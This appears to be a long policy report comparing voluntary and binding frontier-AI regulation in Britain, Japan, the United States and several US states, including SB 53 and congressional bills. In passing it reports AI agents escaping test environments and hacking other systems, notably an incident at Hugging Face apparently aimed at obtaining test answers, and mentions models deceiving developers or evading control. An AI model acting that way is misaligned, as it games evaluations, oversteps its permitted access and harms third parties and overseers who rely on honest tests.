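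But a country can regulate what companies sell there, wherever they are based. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a system on the European market, and Chun and colleagues reported an expectation that companies elsewhere would follow it out of economic necessity, which lawyers call the "Brussels effect". Lord Black of Brentwood gave peers a British example. Google had just announced that it would give publishers more control over the use of their work worldwide, after Britain's competition regulator introduced binding requirements for search. He took this as evidence that large technology companies will not flee proportionate rules.

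The Brussels effect depends on a market too valuable for companies to leave. Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, and a developer could release its best models there late or not at all. Fear of rivals may therefore be a better reason for Britain to be cautious about binding regulation than for the United States, which has authority over most of the leading developers.

But if every government accepts this premise, none will regulate first. The premise is a reason to seek common rules, and some opponents of national regulation agree. Young wanted a transnational framework, written with the United States and based on First Amendment principles, that countries could build into trade agreements.

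### Better for now, or better for good

The premise that the science is immature will no longer hold once reliable tests exist, nor will the premise about rivals if they adopt the same rules. Anyone who relies on these two premises alone is arguing only for a delay in binding regulation, and should be able to name the evidence or agreement that would end it.

The arguments about speed and trust have no such time limit. In twenty years, guidance will still be easier to revise than a statute, and companies will probably still be more open with people who cannot fine them. Someone who gives these arguments great weight could oppose compulsory testing even if testing became an exact science. The cost argument will also continue to apply to small firms, though it was never strong for the largest developers.

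The weakness of the "for now" position is that it seldom sets a date for legislation. A government can agree that legislation will be needed eventually and keep putting it off, as British governments have since 2023.

### The United Kingdom: from white paper to Manchester Compact

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published the white paper in March 2023. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to introduce a legal duty for regulators to take them into account later, unless the system worked well without one.

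In its February 2024 response, the government moved closer to legislation. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), it accepted that its approach might miss serious risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, because they have too many uses to fit within any single regulator's remit. Computer Weekly reported that the government thought voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk". It still declined to impose binding measures, because it thought that even narrow rules could fail to address the risks and go out of date if introduced too soon.

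Labour won the election that July and promised in the King's Speech to impose binding regulation on the developers of the most powerful models. In January 2025 Caputo still listed a British frontier AI bill among the laws due that year, but none appeared. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, though it included a "regulating for growth" bill that would let businesses test new products under supervision.

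When Harper asked in the June debate why the government had changed its mind, Lloyd replied that AI is a general-purpose technology with many applications, that existing regulators understand their own sectors, and that most AI systems should therefore be regulated at the point of use. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 response, which gave frontier models' many uses as the reason sector regulators might miss their risks. Point-of-use regulation makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical device, but it is less clear which sector regulator would be responsible for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

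Narayan had given a fuller defence in February, when he doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit the technology. He preferred to have the institute examine models before release and to enforce existing law afterwards. He also said the government had acted quickly when it found a gap, by seeking powers to bring more chatbots under online safety law. But when Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked whether the government had completed an analysis of gaps in AI regulation as a whole, he said he had not seen one. If the government is holding off "for now" until it understands the gaps, it needs to be looking for them.

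By October Narayan had another reason. He told the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to lawyers. John Buyers of the firm CMS thought the minister was overstating the position, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners but is not banned from training. Even a ban on training in Britain would not cover models that companies train in California and sell to British customers.

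On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build their successors without human control. He proposed four guardrails: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham told Byrne's committee that the experts might work inside the companies' laboratories.

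Britain will seek agreement on these points as a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) gave November 2027 as the target date. The government has set no timetable for a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee called for legislation in September, but Burnham indicated, when asked about a bill, that common international principles should come first. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

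The government's reason for waiting has changed. In 2024 ministers wanted to understand the risks better before they legislated, but by 2026 the prime minister was describing the risks as urgent and wanted other countries to move too. The new reason is more defensible for a medium-sized country whose most important AI suppliers are foreign, but it makes the timing of any British law depend on governments that may never agree. President Trump told the United Nations in September, hours before Burnham spoke there, that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Burnham acknowledged, however, that the pace of development might force governments to start introducing safeguards before the 2027 summit.

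### Japan: a law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Much of the Act concerns the government's own work. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Act creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including all cabinet ministers, to prepare a national plan for AI. Businesses' only obligation, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), is to cooperate with national and local government policies. Cooperation includes following official guidelines and taking part in government surveys and research. A company that refuses faces no legal penalty.

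The lack of fines was deliberate. Japan's leaders worried less about reckless developers than about low investment and slow adoption of AI by the public and businesses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* traced the law to the government's ambition to make Japan the "most AI-friendly country" in the world, and found that it avoids strict rules and penalties to encourage investment and experimentation. This applies the cost premise to a whole economy, since a government that wants more companies to try AI has little reason to deter them with fines.

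Other Japanese laws are still binding, and Oh-Ebashi (2025), a Japanese law firm, noted that those on personal data, copyright and misleading sales practices all apply to AI. But these laws deal with familiar harms and would not obviously require a developer to check whether a model can help with a cyberattack. For such checks, Japan depends on guidance and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

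After passing the Act, both chambers adopted a non-binding resolution urging stronger measures against deepfakes and other harmful uses of AI. Hogan Lovells (2025), an international law firm, thought the Act might lead to much bigger regulatory changes and advised businesses to keep watching. The Cabinet Office has since approved the first national plan, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, which still described the law as having no monetary penalties. A later government could use the same structure to introduce firmer duties, so the Act is compatible with either version of the voluntary position.

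### The United States: testing as part of a race

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI. His administration published its replacement strategy, the AI Action Plan, that July. BBB National Programs' *Understanding the Global AI Risk-Reward Ratio* summarised the plan's priorities as deregulation, private-sector leadership, faster environmental approvals for infrastructure, and the promotion of American AI standards abroad, with close attention to China. BBB National Programs has an interest in light regulation because it runs self-regulation schemes for industry, but it describes the plan's direction fairly.

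This argument depends mainly on the premise about rivals. If the United States is in a race, any rule that slows its companies helps China, and whoever proposes the rule bears the burden of proof. The plan still tasked the US institute with evaluating frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. This lets the government learn about a dangerous ability without gaining the power to delay an American product.

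It is unclear whether the administration regards this policy as temporary. The plan argued that AI is too important to smother in bureaucracy at such an early stage, which implies that the policy might change later. But a race with China has no obvious end, and the administration has since become firmer, ruling out mandatory licensing in its executive order of June 2026.

The race argument also leaves out the people expected to use AI. BBB National Programs cited a KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 46% trusted AI systems. If distrust keeps hospitals and businesses from adopting AI, a country could build the best models and still lose much of the benefit. Supporters of the voluntary approach can answer that government testing builds trust without a new law. But testing can build trust only if the public sees some of the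 results, and the US institute stopped publishing its reports in 2026.

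## The case for binding regulation

Most advocates of binding regulation accept the institutes' tests but object that a company can decline a test, or release the model whatever the result. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate about this. The groups called the companies' recent transparency commitments a step forward, but one that would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked Congress to require independent audits and to let the government set enforceable safety standards.

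The case for binding regulation has five premises, and they do not all support the same law. Some are reasons to fine a company that skips its tests, while others would justify only a duty to report or a right for an institute to see a model before release.

### Harm falls on people outside the company

A developer that releases a model collects the revenue, but much of the damage from a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen would fall on people who never dealt with the company. Economists call such damage an externality. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will test less than the public would want, even if its managers are careful and no competitor is rushing them.

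Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that AI companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies' systems when she and two colleagues announced a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The owners of those systems had not built the models or agreed to the tests. Such escapes can also happen before a model is on sale, so a law that applied only from release could miss them. ARI and its allies want independent examination before a company uses a model internally as well as before it sells one.

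One reply is that liability can give developers a reason to test without a regulator, if courts make them pay for the harm their models cause. This works best for harms that are moderate in size and easy to trace. The victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attackers used, and a company can lose no more than it owns, which would not cover the damage from a pandemic.

The liability rule also still has to be written. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on one regulatory blueprint, described liability as the hardest part to define. The blueprint relied on liability for severe harms to give its other duties consequences, but it stated liability as a single principle and left the workable standard for later.

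The externality argument is therefore much stronger for catastrophic harms than for ordinary faults. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, made the same distinction. It called catastrophic risks "too consequential to leave optional" but accepted voluntary checks for unreliable business software and for chatbots that might steer a teenager toward self-harm. Parents might disagree that voluntary checks are enough for such chatbots.

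### Competition rewards skipping tests

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each can test it fully or skip the tests. The payoffs below are invented and measure benefit to the companies, excluding any harm to the public.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A skips** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

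If B tests, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Skipping is better by 1 either way, and B faces the same choice. So both skip and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if both managers sincerely believe in testing.

An unenforced promise to test doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty for skipping does. If the expected penalty is *p*, A gets 4 − *p* from skipping when B tests and 1 − *p* when B skips. Testing still gets A 3 when B tests and 0 when B skips. Once *p* is more than 1, testing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both then test and get 3 each, and neither is penalized.

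The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a regulator catches one breach in four, a fine of *F* has an expected cost of *F*/4, so the fine must exceed 4 to deter skipping, which is more than a company earns from skipping testing even in its best case. If the regulator catches every breach, any fine above 1 is enough. Inspection and fines can therefore substitute for each other, but better inspection lets the regulator avoid fines large enough to ruin a company.

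Real penalties may be too small by this measure. The July 2026 version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer that committed one violation for 30 days would risk up to $30 million. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, its expected penalty would be at most $7.5 million, and a company that could earn more than that from a month's head start would still profit. The penalty would be higher if a regulator found several violations at once.

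The penalty can also come from outside the law. Customers might refuse to buy an untested model, insurers might charge its developer more, and a scandal might drive away staff and investors. If the combined expected loss from these is more than 1, the companies will test without a statute. A hospital or bank that buys AI services has good reasons to ask for test results and may have more influence over a developer than a small government office does.

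Customers and insurers, like regulators, can penalize a company for skipping safety tests only if they find out. If they notice one time in four, their reaction must cost the company more than four times what it saved by skipping the tests in order to deter it, and the same is true of a fine. Skipped tests are hard for them to notice when evaluation results stay confidential. Customers also care mainly about harm to themselves. A firm that buys a coding assistant may want proof that the code works but have little interest in whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power station.

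Companies could also sustain testing because they release models repeatedly. A could agree to test for as long as B does and to skip for good if B ever skips. Suppose each company values the next release at a fraction *d* of the present one. Testing forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Skipping now brings 4, followed by 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Testing is at least as good when *d* is one-third or more, a condition that a company planning to stay in business can easily meet.

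The agreement fails if A cannot tell whether B tested, or if one early release could give B a permanent lead. In the second case, A has no later round in which to punish B. Many people in the industry expect large and lasting advantages from being first, so repetition is probably a weaker safeguard in AI than in most other businesses.

The example also shows why legislators should worry about foreign rivals. If the law makes A test but cannot reach B, B will skip testing and A will get 0, which is less than the 1 it got when neither tested. This is a good argument for a law that covers every serious competitor selling in the market, but the same problem limits what any one country can achieve.

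### A company that never signs is untouched

An evaluation agreement applies only to the companies that sign it. By May 2026, five companies had signed with the US institute, but Meta had not. A new or foreign developer might not sign either, and the companies with the weakest safeguards have the most to lose from a test.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, welcomed the biggest AI companies' calls for regulation and liked the idea of independent monitors working inside them. But he thought that only legislation could make every company accept a monitor. He compared the situation to social media, where he thought Congress had failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

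Defenders of voluntary testing can point out that the Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier laboratories, so five agreements may cover most of the risk. An institute can also test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Statutes have limited reach as well. The July FRONTIER Act divided companies into frontier developers, large frontier developers and very large frontier developers, with heavier duties for the larger ones. All of them had to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks when they released it, but the section on independent verification was aimed at the very large ones.

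A small company that developed a dangerous AI capability cheaply could escape the main checks under either a statute or a voluntary agreement. But legislators choose the gaps in a statute and can close them, whereas a voluntary agreement lets each company decide whether to join.

### Private promises lack democratic authority

A model that speeds up vaccine research may also help a terrorist, and no test can determine how much of that risk is worth accepting for the benefit. Someone has to decide, and a company that writes its own safety framework decides for millions of people who cannot vote its managers out. ARI and the other groups therefore asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set the standards.

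Some decisions, such as whether to ban a technology, are well beyond the scope of any evaluation agreement. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Few advocates of binding regulation go that far, but if the public wanted such a ban, only a legislature could impose it on every company.

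Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that elected governments chose it. Japan's parliament passed a law without fines, and the American and British governments answer to voters for their policies. Even under a statute, unelected officials or private experts usually write the technical rules.

Companies can influence a statute as well. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. He also feared that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later. A binding rule can therefore still mainly serve the companies it regulates. The democratic argument is a good reason for a legislature to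 decide in public, but the legislature may not choose strict rules.

### An institute that depends on goodwill cannot insist

An institute that needs a company's permission to test its models has to be careful about what it asks for. If it demands another month, publishes an embarrassing result or refuses to approve a safeguard, the company may give it less access to the next model. The UK institute could do little when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. A legal right of access would let an institute ask for more without risking its access to future models.

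The US institute, CAISI, may not be able to use that right. Under the blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, models would have to pass through a testing "gate", and the reviewers warned that this gate would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI's staff and tools would have to keep pace with every frontier release. On its present budget, it would probably have to approve models after a superficial look or delay releases while it caught up. Superficial approvals would give false reassurance, and delays would soon turn companies and their customers against the law.

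The Washington Examiner article supported mandatory verification but acknowledged that "the tests don't exist yet". An earlier bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a secure testing programme to give Congress empirical data for later decisions about regulation. A legislature that follows this order can secure access to models now and set the pass mark when it knows more, but it would still have to pay for a much larger institute.

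### What Congress is considering

By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Most of the attention has gone to a few that deal with frontier models.

The FRONTIER Act, the oldest of these, grew out of a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June. The draft would have overridden (pre-empted) state AI laws for three years. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the parts on frontier models as a separate bill. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*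 noted that this took only seven weeks. The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *FRONTIER Act*.

Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

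The proposals have become stricter since then. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Jacobs, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the date on his news release (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, and each would let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws.

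| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must meet | Safety standards that the government sets | Conditions for a licence | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government |
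| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |

Hashim and colleagues considered SAFE the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. In the two-developer example, evaluators who work inside the company raise the chance of catching a breach, so a smaller fine would deter it. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which directly addresses the externality.

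SAFE would go beyond testing by letting the US institute limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or the resources used to develop them, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the institute could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors. An evaluation agreement could hardly achieve this, because a company that agreed to slow down would fall behind any rival that did not.

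MONITOR would create a licensing system, so delays would hurt the company, and the government would not have to prove in an emergency that a model was dangerous. But an understaffed regulator could hold up harmless models.

The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. Its supporters think fixed rules would soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" would work better than trying to write perfect rules and freeze them. Under the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner, the verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to the US institute at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. This gives the company a hearing before a judge, but it is slower than an order from a minister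 and requires an attorney general willing to sue.

Private verifiers could develop new tests faster than a government office and could probably pay better. But if developers are free to choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers could also compete by being lenient. The regulator's power to license verifiers is the main protection against this. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that government testing might be quicker and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, since there are only about five laboratories to cover. That seems right for now, provided Congress pays for the staff.

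The biggest weakness of the SAFE draft is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other duties would start only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028, and several generations of models could appear before then. The July version of FRONTIER allowed 180 days for writing rules. Any of these laws needs some delay so that the regulator can hire people and define its standards. The early emergency power is a sensible compromise, though the Secretary would have to judge what counts as dangerous before the regular testing system existed.

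Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework without legislative text. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set the standards, the government and third parties would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. A committee aide said government specialists could check whether a model helps design a biological or nuclear weapon, since that takes national security expertise, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment.

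Developers would also have to disclose risks and report safety incidents, including unsafe self-improvement. The framework does not specify who could block a release or when the duties would start. The aide said that enforcement would be worked out in later discussions and could include civil or criminal penalties. Until enforcement is settled, the framework is not fully binding. It is still a clear change for Cantwell, who earlier in 2026 co-sponsored a bill directing NIST's AI centre to develop voluntary testing standards.

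Cantwell's views matter more since the midterm elections, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and she could return as chair of the committee. But any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and SAFE has one Republican sponsor. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, has spoken of a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, which might fit with outside verifiers. But he disagrees with the sponsors of all three bills in wanting a federal standard to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws.

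### Massachusetts and Westminster

The disagreement over pre-emption matters to states considering their own rules. A Massachusetts Senate provision deals with independent evaluators, the same kind of outside check that MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on. If the state adopted it, a federal law that set only a minimum would leave room for it, while a federal law like the Senate negotiators' September draft could override it. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for this reason, and Maloy said she wanted Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards.

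State rules let legislators try different kinds of evaluation before Congress settles on one, but a developer may face several sets of tests for a single model. If the states' requirements are similar, the developer can meet the strictest and satisfy the rest. Conflicting requirements raise compliance costs without making the model any safer.

Of the five premises, the one about goodwill applies most directly to Britain. Ministers there had defended the voluntary system by pointing to the UK institute's access to unreleased models. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill.

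A British bill would have less power over releases than an American one. Parliament could require a developer to submit a model before selling it in Britain and fine a company that refused. It could not easily stop a Californian company from releasing the model everywhere else, and people in Britain would still be exposed to attacks by foreigners who used it. The most useful binding rule for Britain may be one that gives the institute a right of access to models. British experts could then learn what a model can do in time to warn hospitals, banks and power companies, even if the developer released it anyway.

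## The case for writing voluntary practice into law

Advocates of a middle position want institutes, companies and standards bodies to keep working out how to test models and manage risks, and want the law to make companies follow the results. This approach is called co-regulation. European law has regulated toys and machinery in roughly this way since the 1980s. The law requires products to be safe, standards bodies write the specifications, and a product that meets them is presumed to comply with the law.

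The position appeals to people who accept one premise from each side. They think the science of testing is too young for a legislature to fix the tests in a statute, and that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage, so promises must be backed by penalties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called its version "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explained the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*: rules written too early could entrench ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed, so an early law should aim to produce evidence for later ones.

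A legislature can write voluntary practice into law in three main ways. It can require each company to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes the company's own rules legally binding. It can set a broad duty and accept adherence to a code of practice, written by experts with help from industry, as one way to show compliance. Or it can refer in the statute to a technical standard written by an outside body. California relies mainly on companies' own frameworks and the European Union on a code, and both leave room for outside standards.

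### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A small firm with a dangerous model could escape most of the law, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that it might have to legislate again for such firms.

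The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law leaves harms such as biased hiring tools or a chatbot that harms one teenager to other laws.

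A large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects its model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

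Some of these duties are weaker than they look. The statute only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" using standards and outside assessors, so a company could write that it seldom uses either and still have described its approach. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* described the frameworks as having to show alignment with national and international standards and include independent assessments, which is more than the statute requires.

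Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so it does not apply to a smaller one that fails to report an incident. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the state caught one violation in four, the expected cost of a violation would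 be at most $250,000, which is unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain much from an early release.

### The first year in California

The first alleged breach came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required at that level, such as protections against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The attorney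 general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Before 2026, this would have been an argument only about whether OpenAI had kept its word. Under SB 53 it is also a legal question, and OpenAI could be fined. But a court would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote itself, and vague wording would probably help the company.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to get the answers to the test. A state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

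Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explained how an event as serious as the Hugging Face attack could fall outside the law. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual death, injury or mass damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest for the attack to meet. They also noted that officials often cannot tell whether an incident shows a higher risk until they have the information that a report would give them. Even when an incident must be reported, the report needs little more than a date and a short description.

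Legislators narrowed the definition with an amendment that, according to the Assembly's analysis, limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

As a result, the public learned about the attack mainly from Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers given access on OpenAI's terms. According to Mission Local, the researchers could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the reporting duty was supposed to inform the state much sooner.

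OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. That bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

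The Governor of California announced the resulting proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They are recommendations for now, but they would change the law so that the state, rather than each company, sets baseline standards. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as at release. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor.

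California found a gap and had a plan to close it within four months, which is a fair point in favor of gradual lawmaking. But the evidence of the gap came from companies' voluntary disclosures and the victim of the attack. SB 53's reporting system contributed very little, although producing evidence was one of the law's main purposes.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have copied most of SB 53, including its thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in early July.

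| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
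| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a framework must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, which is somewhat harder to satisfy with generalities than California's "approaches". The new office can make rules, so it may be able to tighten requirements without a new statute. Large developers pay its costs. A large developer must file a statement of its ownership and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew the statement at least every two years. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement contains nothing about whether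 the model is safe. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act, unlike earlier drafts, has no outside audits or whistleblower protections.

Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reported that Illinois was the first state to require such audits. Under an engrossed version of the bill, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports any material departures from the law's requirements and assesses the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a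 redacted copy of the report. The audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which also lists the penalties.

New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack. All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so an incident that a company did not have to report within 15 days would not have to be reported within 72 hours either.

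The similarity of the three states' laws makes compliance easier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the states had in effect set a national standard, because developers operate the same models everywhere. OpenAI, which backed the New York and Illinois laws, calls this "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become the national ones. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote in an X post quoted by The Next Web that it seemed "kinda like normal federalism" to him.

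### The European Union's code of practice

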